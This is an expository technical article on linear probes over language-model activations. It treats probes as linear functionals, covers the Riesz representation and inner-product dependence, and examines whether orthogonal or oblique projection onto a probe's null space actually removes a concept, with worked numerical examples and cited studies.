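# Linear Probes as Linear Functionals, and Whether Projecting onto a Probe's Null Space Removes a Concept from a Model's Activations

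## Activations, probes and four meanings of "removed"

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to test whether they carry some property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word or the gender of the person a sentence describes. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the total determines its answer. Projecting the internal numbers onto the probe's *null space*, the set of vectors for which the weighted sum is zero, makes that total zero for every input. The common description of this as erasing the property from the network combines several claims, some of them much stronger than the algebra supports.

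### Activations and concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer of its neural network produces a list of d numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is an *activation*, a vector x in d-dimensional space. Much of the early probing work used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and in its standard version d is 768. Word embeddings, an older technology, store one fixed vector per word regardless of context, and the same algebra applies to them.

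A *concept* is a labelled property of the input. For a token drawn at random from a body of text, the activation X and the concept's label Z are random variables. Any claim about removal is about how X and Z vary together in that body of text, and it can be false for another. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a set of biographies from many professions, where gender may be unpredictable from the vectors over the whole set but predictable among the nurses.

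### Training a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled text, stores the activations, and leaves the network itself unchanged. For a concept with two values the probe computes a score s = w·x + b, where the weight vector w and the number b are what training has to find, and it predicts one class when s is positive and the other when s is negative. Write y = +1 for the first class and y = −1 for the second. The usual training methods differ in the quantity they minimise, averaged over the training examples:

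- logistic regression: log(1 + e^(−ys));
- a linear support vector machine: max(0, 1 − ys), plus a penalty on the length of w;
- least squares: (y − s)².

All of these are convex problems, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Their solutions for w can differ, so the phrase "the direction of a concept" is ambiguous. With more than two classes, w becomes a matrix with one row of weights per class.

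Classifiers of this kind on word embeddings date back to at least 2015, according to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The method has changed little since. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) took activations from every block of each model, averaged them over the tokens, rescaled each coordinate using only the training data, fitted a logistic regression and scored it on held-out examples.

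### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT that scored 93.5% on named-entity tags (labels for names of people, places and so on) and 85.1% on whether a word begins a phrase. Always guessing the most common label scores 86.1% on the entity tags and 59.3% on phrase starts, so the phrase-start result is stronger despite its lower accuracy.

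A constant guess is still a weak baseline, because a probe can score well by recognising individual words and memorising an answer for each. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, the same in every context, and trained probes to predict it from the activations of the language model ELMo. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags; a probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. ELMo's training could not have put the random tags into its activations, so accuracy on them reflects word recognition and memorisation. Researchers still run such controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), all 50 of the main probes on two current open models outperformed copies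 trained on shuffled labels.

The control experiment also has a consequence for removal. Many English words have one usual part of speech, so an activation with enough information to identify the word also has information about its part of speech. Removing all the information about part of speech therefore means losing some of the information about which word it is.

An activation can also contain information that a linear probe can't extract. Alain and Bengio start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a layer computed only from the previous layer can't hold more information about the answer than that layer does. Yet probes do better on later layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe at one point had an error rate of 77%, while a probe at a deeper point with the same number of channels (1,024) had an error rate of 51%. The deeper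 layer can't contain more information about the picture's class, but it holds that information in a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of the image file as hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person who needed to escape the lion couldn't use it.

### Why remove a concept

One reason to remove a concept is fairness. An employer who uses a language model to screen applicants may want it to ignore race and gender, and instructions in the prompt do not reliably achieve this. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias prompts worked in simple tests, but that gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared once they added realistic details such as a company's name and culture. They then edited the activations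 of the open models. For each attribute, they took the mean difference (the vector from one group's average activation to the other's), rescaled it, and moved every activation's component along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. They measured hiring decisions, so the result leaves open whether a new probe could still detect race in the edited activations.

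The other motive is scientific. A probe shows that a concept can be decoded, but a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), stresses that this does not show whether the model uses it. Decoding may be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but it is not enough to explain the model's behaviour. Elazar and colleagues therefore proposed removing the concept, letting the rest of the network run, and checking whether its predictions get worse.

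### From a hand-picked direction to learned ones

Removal by projection became widely known through work on word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied it to 300-dimensional vectors trained on Google News. They credit Ben Schmidt, who proposed a simpler version in a 2015 blog post. They took ten pairs of words such as *she* and *he* or *daughter* and *son*, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and computed the unit vector g that accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences. They then removed the component along g from the vector v of each word that should be gender-neutral, replacing v with v − (v·g)g, and rescaled the result to unit length. A further step made both words in pairs like *guy* and *gal* equally distant from every neutral word.

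The edit worked well by the measures Bolukbasi and colleagues chose. They had the embedding generate 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y", and crowd workers judged 19% of them stereotyped before the edit and 6% after. Scores on standard word-similarity tests hardly changed. They recognized that gender might also persist indirectly, for example through the closeness of *receptionist* to *softball*. They reported some improvement there but had no ground truth to measure it against.

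Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remained after the edit. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words of the original embedding, excluding words like *mother* that are gendered by definition, and clustered the edited vectors without gender labels. The two clusters matched the original leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier, trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others, scored 88.9%, down from 98.3%. Both scores stayed high because subtracting one component out of 300 barely changes the distances between most pairs of words, so *nurse* stays near *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher* even when it is no nearer to *she* than to *he*. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it.

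The clustering result suggests that even a linear probe could recover the gender information left after the projection, with no need for a nonlinear one. K-means assigns each word to the nearer of two centres, so the boundary between the two clusters is a flat hyperplane. A linear probe, which is a rule of the form w·x + b, could therefore still sort the words by gender with 92.5% accuracy.

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues learned the projections from trained probes instead of hand-picked pairs, and repeated the projection until new probes failed. *LEACE* (2023) then gave the exact condition under which every linear probe fails.

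### Four claims

Someone who reports that an edit "removed" a concept may mean any of the following.

| Claim | Test |
| --- | --- |
| 1. This probe's score no longer varies. | Give the edited activations to the old probe: it returns the same score for every input. |
| 2. No refitted linear probe beats a constant guess. | Train new linear probes from scratch on edited activations: none reaches a lower loss than a fixed guess based on class frequencies. |
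| 3. The activation carries no information about the concept. | Compare the distribution of edited activations across the values of Z: it is identical for all of them. |
| 4. The model's behaviour no longer depends on the concept. | Change only the concept in the input and run the model with the edit in place: the output stays the same. |

Projecting onto a probe's null space guarantees claim 1 by construction, but it does not guarantee claims 2, 3 or 4. Suppose activations of one class are at (2, 1) and those of the other are at (−2, −1). A probe with w = (1, 0) classifies every point correctly. The projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which moves the classes to (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the old probe gives both the same score. But a new probe with w = (0, 1) classifies every point correctly, so claims 2 and 3 are false. Claim 4 is also false if the network's next layer takes its input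 from the second coordinate.

Testing for removal requires *refitted* probes because an edit can ruin an old probe simply by rescaling the space. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) covers a filter that shrinks some directions but reduces none to zero. Freshly trained probes averaged 89.3% balanced accuracy both before and after filtering, because new weights can undo any shrinking that stops short of zero. Even when new probes fail, the guarantee holds only for the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that estimation error can let a probe beat chance on fresh examples.

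Claim 3 implies claim 2. If the edited activation is independent of Z, knowing it does not change the probability of any label, so no function of it, linear or otherwise, can improve on the best constant guess. The converse is false. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a single coordinate equals 0 for every member of one class and −1 or +1 with equal probability for members of the other. Both classes average zero, so the best weight for logistic regression is exactly zero, and the probe makes the same guess for every case. But the absolute value of the coordinate always identifies the class. Whether a probe "beats" a constant guess also depends on the measure. In this example, a threshold at 0.5 classifies 75% of cases correctly, although no linear probe has a lower loss than the constant guess.

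Claim 3 is also the hardest to verify. A nonlinear classifier that predicts Z from the edited activations refutes it, but if one fails, another might still succeed. The four claims can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. Neither claim 2 nor claim 3 implies claim 1, since the old probe's score may still vary for reasons unrelated to Z.

Removing the information about a concept from an activation guarantees that behaviour no longer depends on the concept only if everything the model could learn about the concept passes through that activation. *LEACE* relies on the same inequality that Alain and Bengio used: an output cannot carry more information about Z than the hidden states that produced it. But an edit at one token does not remove the concept from other tokens, and later layers can read it from there. Claim 2 is even weaker evidence that behaviour is independent of the concept, because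 later layers are nonlinear and could recover the concept by computing something like the absolute value in the example above.

Conversely, a model's behaviour can be independent of a concept that probes can still read from its activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) constructed such a case in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that attention to tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. The probe had a hidden layer, so these figures don't show that tense was linearly readable. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, starting the same type of encoder from random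 vectors lowered probe accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

Elazar and colleagues found something similar in BERT. After they erased linear information about where phrases begin from its last layer, accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%, in a setting where the words themselves were visible in the input. They suggest that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at that layer, and perhaps processes them earlier. This inference depends on how thorough the erasure was. If the edit had only made one probe fail, we would expect the same result from a model that uses the concept along another direction.

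## A probe as a linear functional, and the vector that represents it

The probe w is a rule that turns activations into numbers, so it is a different kind of object from the activations themselves, which are points in the space. Diagrams usually draw w as an arrow among the activations, and people describe the concept as lying along it. Turning the rule into an arrow requires a further choice, and different choices give different arrows. This matters for removal because most edits add or subtract an arrow.

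### The linear part and the bias

A *linear functional* is a function f from vectors to numbers with f(ax + cy) = a·f(x) + c·f(y) for all vectors x and y and all numbers a and c. When the vectors are lists of d numbers, every linear functional is a weighted sum of the entries. Let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Then x = Σ xᵢeᵢ, so f(x) = Σ xᵢf(eᵢ), and the weights are wᵢ = f(eᵢ). Sums and multiples of linear functionals are also linear functionals, so they form a d-dimensional vector space of their own, called the *dual space*.

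A probe's score, s(x) = w·x + b, is a linear functional only when b = 0, because a linear functional sends the zero vector to zero and the score sends it to b. The bias cancels when we subtract one activation's score from another's, so s(x) − s(y) = w·(x − y). Thus w determines how the score varies between activations, while the classifier switches classes where w·x = −b. Projecting an activation onto the null space of w makes w·x zero, which leaves a score of b. If b is −0.3, every projected activation scores −0.3, and the probe assigns them all to the negative class.

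### The Riesz representation theorem

An inner product is a rule that assigns a number ⟨x, y⟩ to each pair of vectors. It is symmetric and linear in each argument, and ⟨x, x⟩ is positive unless x is zero. It defines length and angle, and two vectors are perpendicular when their inner product is zero. On lists of d numbers, every inner product has the form xᵀMy, where xᵀ is x written as a row and M is a symmetric matrix with xᵀMx > 0 for every nonzero x. The dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix I.

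The Riesz representation theorem, in its finite-dimensional form, states that for every linear functional f there is exactly one vector r with f(x) = ⟨r, x⟩ for all x. To prove it, take a basis u₁, …, u_d of vectors that have length one and are perpendicular to each other under the chosen inner product. Every x then equals Σ⟨uᵢ, x⟩uᵢ. Set r = Σ f(uᵢ)uᵢ. By linearity,

⟨r, x⟩ = Σ f(uᵢ)⟨uᵢ, x⟩ = f(Σ⟨uᵢ, x⟩uᵢ) = f(x).

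If a vector q also represented the functional, ⟨r − q, x⟩ would be zero for every x. Taking x = r − q gives ‖r − q‖² = 0, so r = q.

The vector r is the *representing vector* of f. Under the dot product it is w itself, which is why the distinction is easy to miss. Under xᵀMy we need rᵀMx = wᵀx for every x, so Mr = w and

r = M⁻¹w.

The functional has not changed, but the arrow now depends on M.

### One functional, many directions

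For a probe with w = (2, 1), the linear part of the score is 2x₁ + x₂. Here is the vector that represents it under each of three inner products.

| Rows of M | M⁻¹w | Inner product with (1, 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 |
| (2, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| (4.5, 2.5), (2.5, 1.5) | (1, −1) | 5 |

All three vectors represent the same probe, yet the ordinary angle between the first and the last is 72 degrees. In fact, any vector v with w·v > 0 represents w under some inner product, so the probe alone narrows "its direction" only to half of the space. One such inner product has the matrix M = wwᵀ/(w·v) + I − vvᵀ/(v·v), which sends v to w. The last row of the table comes from this formula with v = (1, −1).

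The null space doesn't depend on M, and in this example it is the line of multiples of (1, −2). But the direction perpendicular to that line depends on the inner product, so there are many ways to project onto it.

### What happens when the coordinates change

Suppose we replace every activation x with Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. A difference δ between two activations becomes Aδ. To keep the probe's scores the same, we must replace its weights w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The scores then match because (A⁻ᵀw)·(Ax) = w·x. So differences and weights transform differently, even though both are lists of d numbers.

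The two agree only when A is a rotation or reflection. Suppose δ and w are both (1, 1), and we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 10, as in a change of units. Then δ becomes (1, 10) and w becomes (1, 0.1). Their dot product is still 2, but the angle between them grows from zero to 79 degrees. A probe can therefore "align with" the difference between two classes in one set of units but not in another.

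Some of these changes of coordinates can be made inside a network without changing its output. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, trained a small network on images of digits, multiplied its hidden activations by an invertible matrix, and multiplied the weights of the final linear layer by the inverse. The predictions were identical, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average, and about eight of each activation's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. An arbitrary invertible matrix A can be cancelled this way only when the next step is linear. Many transformer layers first divide an activation by its ordinary length, which a general A would change, so the coordinates inside a transformer are not entirely arbitrary.

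The rule also explains one way a probe trained on a base model can fail on its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning has roughly applied some A to the activations, w should be replaced by A⁻ᵀw. Leask and Al Moubayed found that simple transformations of this type partly explain such failures in some cases. They rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as 10 activations, which makes the probe invariant to these transformations.

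### Probes trained on standardised activations

Researchers often standardise activations before training a probe by subtracting each coordinate's mean μᵢ and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ. If the fitted weights are vᵢ, the score is Σ vᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ plus a constant, so the weight on the original coordinate xᵢ is vᵢ/σᵢ. This is the inverse-transpose rule for a diagonal matrix. Dividing by σᵢ gives large raw weights to coordinates that hardly vary.

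For example, let two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations 10 and 0.1, and let the weights fitted to the standardized coordinates be (2, 0.5). The first coordinate produces 94% of the variance of the score. The raw weights are (0.2, 5), which point almost exactly along the second axis, and less than 0.2% of the activations' total variance lies in that direction. Orthogonally projecting out the raw weight vector makes the probe's score constant by setting the second coordinate to about −0.04 times the first, so that the two terms cancel. The first coordinate barely changes, so a refitted probe could easily recover the concept from it.

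Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked for this problem by comparing how much activations vary along a probe's direction and along random directions. In most of the models and tasks, the probe's direction had tens of times as much variation. The exception was a pretrained Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, fine-tuned to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits is odd or even. Its ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Jiang treats any ratio below three as too low to support a conclusion, so although deleting the direction lowered task accuracy by only 0.02%, this result is not taken as evidence that the model does not use the information.

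### Reading and writing

*Reading* a concept requires a functional, which turns an activation into a score, while *writing* it requires a vector that we can add to the activation. Adding v raises the score by w·v. Many different vectors have the same w·v and so raise the score equally, but they differ in what else they change.

Suppose a concept y is −1 or +1, n is unrelated noise with mean zero, and the activation is (y + n, n). The probe w = (1, −1) recovers y exactly. The second coordinate has no information about y by itself, and its weight serves only to subtract the noise from the first. If an activation has y = −1, adding the difference between the class means, (2, 0), changes y to +1 and leaves n alone. Adding w also raises the probe's score by 2 and changes y to +1, but it changes the noise from n to n − 1 as well.

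This distinction comes from brain imaging. Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, point out that a surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, which the weights of a good decoder may not show. They correct for this by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same correction. In the example above, Σw is a multiple of (1, 0), so the correction recovers the right axis. Σw is also the vector that represents w under the inner product with M = Σ⁻¹. For a two-class probe fitted by least squares, w is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, so Σw points along the mean difference δ.

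Experiments on neural networks fit this account. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that linear classifiers predict concepts accurately, but their weights represent the concepts' directions imprecisely. Directions built to ignore distracting signals did better at correcting a model's reliance on artefacts in its data. Probe weights also vary more with the training data than other estimates of a direction do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar weight vectors. Their median cosine similarity was 0.82 for one model and 0.84 for the other, compared with 0.99 for both the mean difference and the covariance-corrected direction.

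A more direct test is to add the vectors to the activations and observe the model's output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) varied the direction continuously and compared the results at a fixed level of side effects. The direction that best predicted a concept differed from the one that best steered the model towards it. This difference was clearer for truthfulness and sentiment than for whether the model knows an answer. Whether an intermediate direction outperformed the mean difference depended on the concept, the layer and the texts.

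### An inner product based on the model's vocabulary

Even if reading and writing directions differ under the dot product, they might match under another inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for such an inner product at the last layer of a language model. At that layer, the model has an activation λ for the text so far and a fixed vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

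They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as *king* and *queen*. Suppose the differences γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*), γ(*woman*) − γ(*man*) and so on all point in the same direction, g. The log-odds of *queen* over *king* equal λ·(γ(*queen*) − γ(*king*)), which is a positive multiple of λ·g. So g acts as a probe on activations, even though it is built from output words. Unlike a trained probe, g does not pick up correlations in the data. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe for gender might also respond to whether the text is in French, but g would not.

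The writing direction h should raise the odds of this concept without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it. Park and colleagues call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and English-or-French are separable because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since the output can't be switched to both languages at once. h must therefore satisfy h·g > 0, and h·g′ = 0 for the word direction g′ of every concept causally separable from this one.

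Training does not determine which inner product to use, because replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore require a *causal inner product* on the word vectors, meaning one where gᵀMg′ = 0 for every pair of separable concepts. They then use a Riesz argument to find h. The functional that sends a word difference v to gᵀMv is positive at g and zero at each separable g′, as hᵀv must be. If g and d − 1 such directions form a basis, these conditions determine h up to a positive scale, so we can take h = Mg. By the inverse-transpose rule, the matching inner product on activations has the matrix M⁻¹, and under it Mg represents the functional g.

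To find M, they assume that the scores of separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. This assumption does not determine d positive numbers in M. They set these to one, admitting they have no principle for doing so, and obtain M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using this inner product is equivalent to *whitening* the word vectors, that is, transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction.

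The other assumptions are demanding. The theory requires each concept to have two values that we can read off the next word, which excludes properties like truthfulness that no pair of single words expresses. It also requires word differences to be exactly parallel. In the 4,096-dimensional model that Park and colleagues tested, the basis condition requires, for each concept, 4,095 other concepts separable from it. The theory covers only the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, whereas probing and steering studies often work in the middle of a network.

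### Tests of the causal inner product

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For 26 of them, the word differences aligned with a common direction far better than differences between random words did; the exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction separated activations from French and Spanish Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. Park and colleagues then added multiples of Cov(γ)⁻¹g for gender to the activation for "Long live the", and *queen* replaced *king* as the most likely next word. Across their test sentences, this intervention barely changed the log-odds of *King* over *king*.

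Most separable pairs were also nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but this turned out to be much weaker evidence. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* applied the same whitening to Gemma-2B and found near-perpendicular directions for joy and sadness, for categories filled with random objects, and even for random word vectors from an untrained matrix. The cosine similarity of two random vectors in d dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, so we should expect near-zero values by default.

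Some of Park and colleagues' values are far from zero where we would expect them to be, among verb forms and among pairs of languages. They could cite this in reply, but some of the pattern may come from the word lists. The pairs *accept*–*accepts* and *accept*–*accepted* share a word, so their differences would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even if the model had assigned every word a random vector of the same length.

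Comparisons with the dot product are more informative, but their results are mixed. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the dot product, although the causal inner product did somewhat better. In Gemma-2B, the dot product failed and the causal inner product still worked. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* suggests that the dot product partly succeeds because gradient descent can favour solutions where independent concepts are nearly perpendicular in the ordinary sense, even though the training objective does not require it. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) decomposed word vectors into sums of a few learned directions, and those directions had no coherent meaning without whitening. A later study of 28 language pairs in three multilingual models, *When Language Representations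 Interact*, found the language concepts largely separable under the causal inner product, but the same objection about random vectors applies to separability alone.

The steering results do not depend on near-zero cosines, but they have a limitation of their own. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, a follow-up by the same three authors and Todd Nief, note that the earlier tests tracked log-odds between chosen words. These can stay constant while probability flows to some unrelated word. The follow-up describes adding a probe's weights directly to an activation as a "type mismatch", and replaces the single inner product with one that changes from activation to activation. Each small step Δλ solves

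Cov(γ | λ)Δλ = εw,

where ε is a small number and Cov(γ | λ) is the covariance of the word vectors weighted by the model's current next-word probabilities. The step is again M⁻¹w, up to scale, and M now measures how much a small move changes the model's output.

In Gemma-3-4B, adding the probe's weights directly to turn verbs into their third-person forms moved probability to unrelated words such as *to* along the way, while the new method moved it from *maintain* to *maintains*. The new method also preserved unrelated predictions better on all three measures, although adding the mean difference directly often did well too. The guarantee assumes that the probe captures only the concept, even for activations far from its training data. For removal, an inner product suited to keeping the model's output stable need not be suited to preventing new probes from detecting the concept. The exact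 conditions for preventing detection involve the covariance of the activations instead.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a probe has a weight matrix W with one row per class and gives K scores, Wx + b. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores, at most K − 1 of which are independent. For two classes, this leaves the single vector w = w₁ − w₂.

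The null space of W can therefore be the wrong subspace to project onto. For example, suppose three classes have rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1). The third coordinate adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on the prediction. But W is invertible, so its null space contains only the zero vector, and projecting onto it would set the whole activation to zero. The differences between rows are combinations of (1, −1, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and their shared null space is the third axis. Projecting onto that axis makes all three probabilities constant and keeps the third coordinate.

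Subtracting the average row from every row of W fixes the problem, because the new rows sum to zero and span at most K − 1 dimensions. Training with a penalty on the squared weights has the same effect, since the penalty is smallest when the average row is zero. In one of Jiang's tasks, for example, the probe predicts one of 11 nesting depths from a 128-dimensional activation, so silencing it requires removing at most ten directions and leaves at least 118. Silencing K separate yes-or-no probes can still require removing K directions, because each probe compares its own score with a threshold, and adding the same amount to every score can change the answers.

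## The null space and the many projections onto it

The null space of a probe with weights w is the set of vectors x for which w·x = 0. Two activations get the same score from the probe exactly when they differ by a vector in this set.

### Dimension, perpendicular and decision boundary

Choose any vector u with w·u ≠ 0. Every activation x then splits into two parts:

x = [x − (w·x / w·u)u] + (w·x / w·u)u.

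The part in brackets lies in the null space, because its dot product with w is w·x − w·x = 0. The other part is a multiple of u, and only this multiple works, because its dot product with w must equal w·x. The null space and u therefore span all d dimensions, so the null space has dimension d − 1. For BERT's 768-dimensional activations, the null space has dimension 767.

A probe's null space can contain more than the axes to which the probe gives zero weight. McCuan (2020) discusses the functional with weights (0, 1, 2) in *Riesz Representation on Rn*. Its null space is a plane that contains the first axis, which has weight zero, and also the vector (0, −2, 1), because −2 + 2 = 0. Projecting onto a null space therefore need not set the coordinates that the probe uses to zero, because it only has to change them so that their contributions cancel.

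By the Riesz theorem, w·x = ⟨r, x⟩, so the null space is the set of vectors perpendicular to the representing vector r. Changing the inner product changes r, and therefore the direction perpendicular to the null space, as in the earlier table, but the null space stays the same.

The decision boundary, where w·x + b = 0, is the null space shifted by −bw/(w·w). Ravfogel and colleagues equate the two in a diagram caption, but they are the same only when b = 0. If w = (2, 1) and b = −4, the boundary passes through (2, 0), while the null space passes through the origin, where w·x + b = −4.

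### The orthogonal projection

The orthogonal projection sends x to the nearest point of the null space. The score changes fastest along w, so try Px = x − tw. Setting w·(x − tw) = 0 gives t = w·x/(w·w), and hence

P = I − wwᵀ/(wᵀw).

Px is the point in the null space nearest to x. For any z in the null space, x − z = tw + (Px − z). The two terms are perpendicular, so ‖x − z‖² = ‖tw‖² + ‖Px − z‖², which is smallest when z = Px. For example, if w = (2, 1) and x = (3, 4), then w·x = 10 and w·w = 5, so t = 2 and Px = (−1, 2).

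The same reasoning shows what happens to the distance between two activations:

‖Px − Py‖² = ‖x − y‖² − (w·(x − y))²/(w·w).

Orthogonal projection preserves the distance between activations with equal scores, and moves other pairs closer only to the extent that their scores differ. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a bound of this kind and argue that, among projections onto the probe's null space, the orthogonal one does the least harm. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also uses orthogonal projections to preserve distances.

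### Every projection onto the null space

The derivation works just as well if we move along some other direction u, provided that w·u ≠ 0. Now t = w·x/(w·u), and

P_u = I − uwᵀ/(wᵀu).

This matrix sends every x into the null space, leaves vectors already in the null space unchanged, and sends u to zero. It depends only on the direction of u, not its length. Every projection onto the null space has this form, because it must leave all d − 1 dimensions of the null space unchanged and is therefore determined by the direction it sends to zero. The projection is orthogonal if u is a multiple of w and oblique otherwise.

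The table shows three projections onto the null space of w = (2, 1), each applied to x = (3, 4). The last column gives the dot product of the result with v = (1, 1), the weights of a second probe. This dot product was 7 before the projection.

| Deleted direction u | (3, 4) moves to | Distance moved | v·x after the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 4.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 4) | 5.0 | 2 |
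| (1, −1) | (−7, 14) | 14.1 | 7 |

All three results lie on the line of multiples of (1, −2), so all three edits set the probe's output to zero. "Deleting u" means making activations that differ by a multiple of u identical. For example, deleting u = (1, 0) moves both (3, 4) and (4, 4) to (−2, 4), while the orthogonal projection moves them to different points, (−1, 2) and (−0.8, 1.6).

So "we projected onto the probe's null space" specifies where the activations land but not what the edit deleted, which can make a large difference. In the earlier example, the activation is (y + n, n), where y is the concept and n is noise, and the probe is w = (1, −1). The orthogonal projection gives (n + y/2, n + y/2), which still varies with y. Deleting u = (1, 0) gives (n, n), which does not depend on y. Both results lie on the same diagonal line, and the original probe outputs zero on both. To find a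 u that leaves nothing for any linear probe to detect, we need to know about the data as well as w.

We can also hold u fixed and vary the subspace we project onto. *LEACE* includes an example where x₁ and the label z are independent, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, and x₂ = x₁ + z. Deleting the second axis orthogonally sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 0), with a mean squared change of 2. An oblique projection that deletes the same axis sends it to (x₁, x₁), with a mean squared change of 1, because x₁ partly predicts x₂. This doesn't contradict Ravfogel and colleagues, whose argument compares projections onto the same subspace. But *LEACE* points out that removing every linear readout constrains only what the projection deletes, so an orthogonal projection is generally not the smallest edit that removes them all.

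Unlike orthogonal projections, oblique projections can lengthen vectors. The worst-case factor is 1/|cos θ|, where θ is the angle between u and w, which is about 3.2 for the last row of the table. *LEACE* reports that in early experiments that edited every layer of a language model, oblique projections made the activations of some models grow until the output was no longer a valid number. The remedy was to blend in an orthogonal projection that deleted the same directions, in the proportion that kept the total variance from growing.

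### What the edit guarantees

For every allowed u and every x,

w·(P_u x) + b = b.

This is an identity, so it holds for any text, including text unlike the probe's training data, and even for a probe with random weights. If the old probe drops to chance after someone edits the activations, that confirms that the code works but provides no evidence about whether the concept was removed.

The identity requires w to be in the same coordinates as the activations, so if a probe was trained on standardised activations, we must first convert its weights back to the original units. Rescaling the edited activations to unit length, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors, keeps them in the null space, because the null space contains every multiple of its members.

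### The effect on other probes

For a second probe with weights v,

v·(P_u x) = v′·x, where v′ = v − (v·u / w·u)w.

Editing the activations therefore has the same effect on this probe as replacing v with v′. Whichever u we choose, v′ is zero only if v is a multiple of w, so a single projection zeroes only the original probe and rescaled copies of it. The projection leaves v unchanged when v·u = 0.

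With the orthogonal projection, v′ is the part of v perpendicular to w. If the cosine similarity of v and w is c, v′ is √(1 − c²) times as long as v, so it shrinks slowly as the two probes become more alike. As we saw earlier, even two versions of the same probe, trained on overlapping data, can have a cosine similarity of 0.82. At that value, projecting onto the null space of one version leaves the other's weight vector with 57% of its length. How well the remaining score predicts the concept depends on the data.

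The same identity applies to the network's own weights when the next step is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues used it to see how their edit affected a classifier that predicts a person's profession from the words in a biography. After they removed the directions found by a series of gender probes, the weights for *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her* changed most. The weights for some apparently unrelated words also changed a lot, perhaps because of accidental correlations in the data. On average, the weights for words considered gender-biased changed 1.23 times as much as those for the whole vocabulary.

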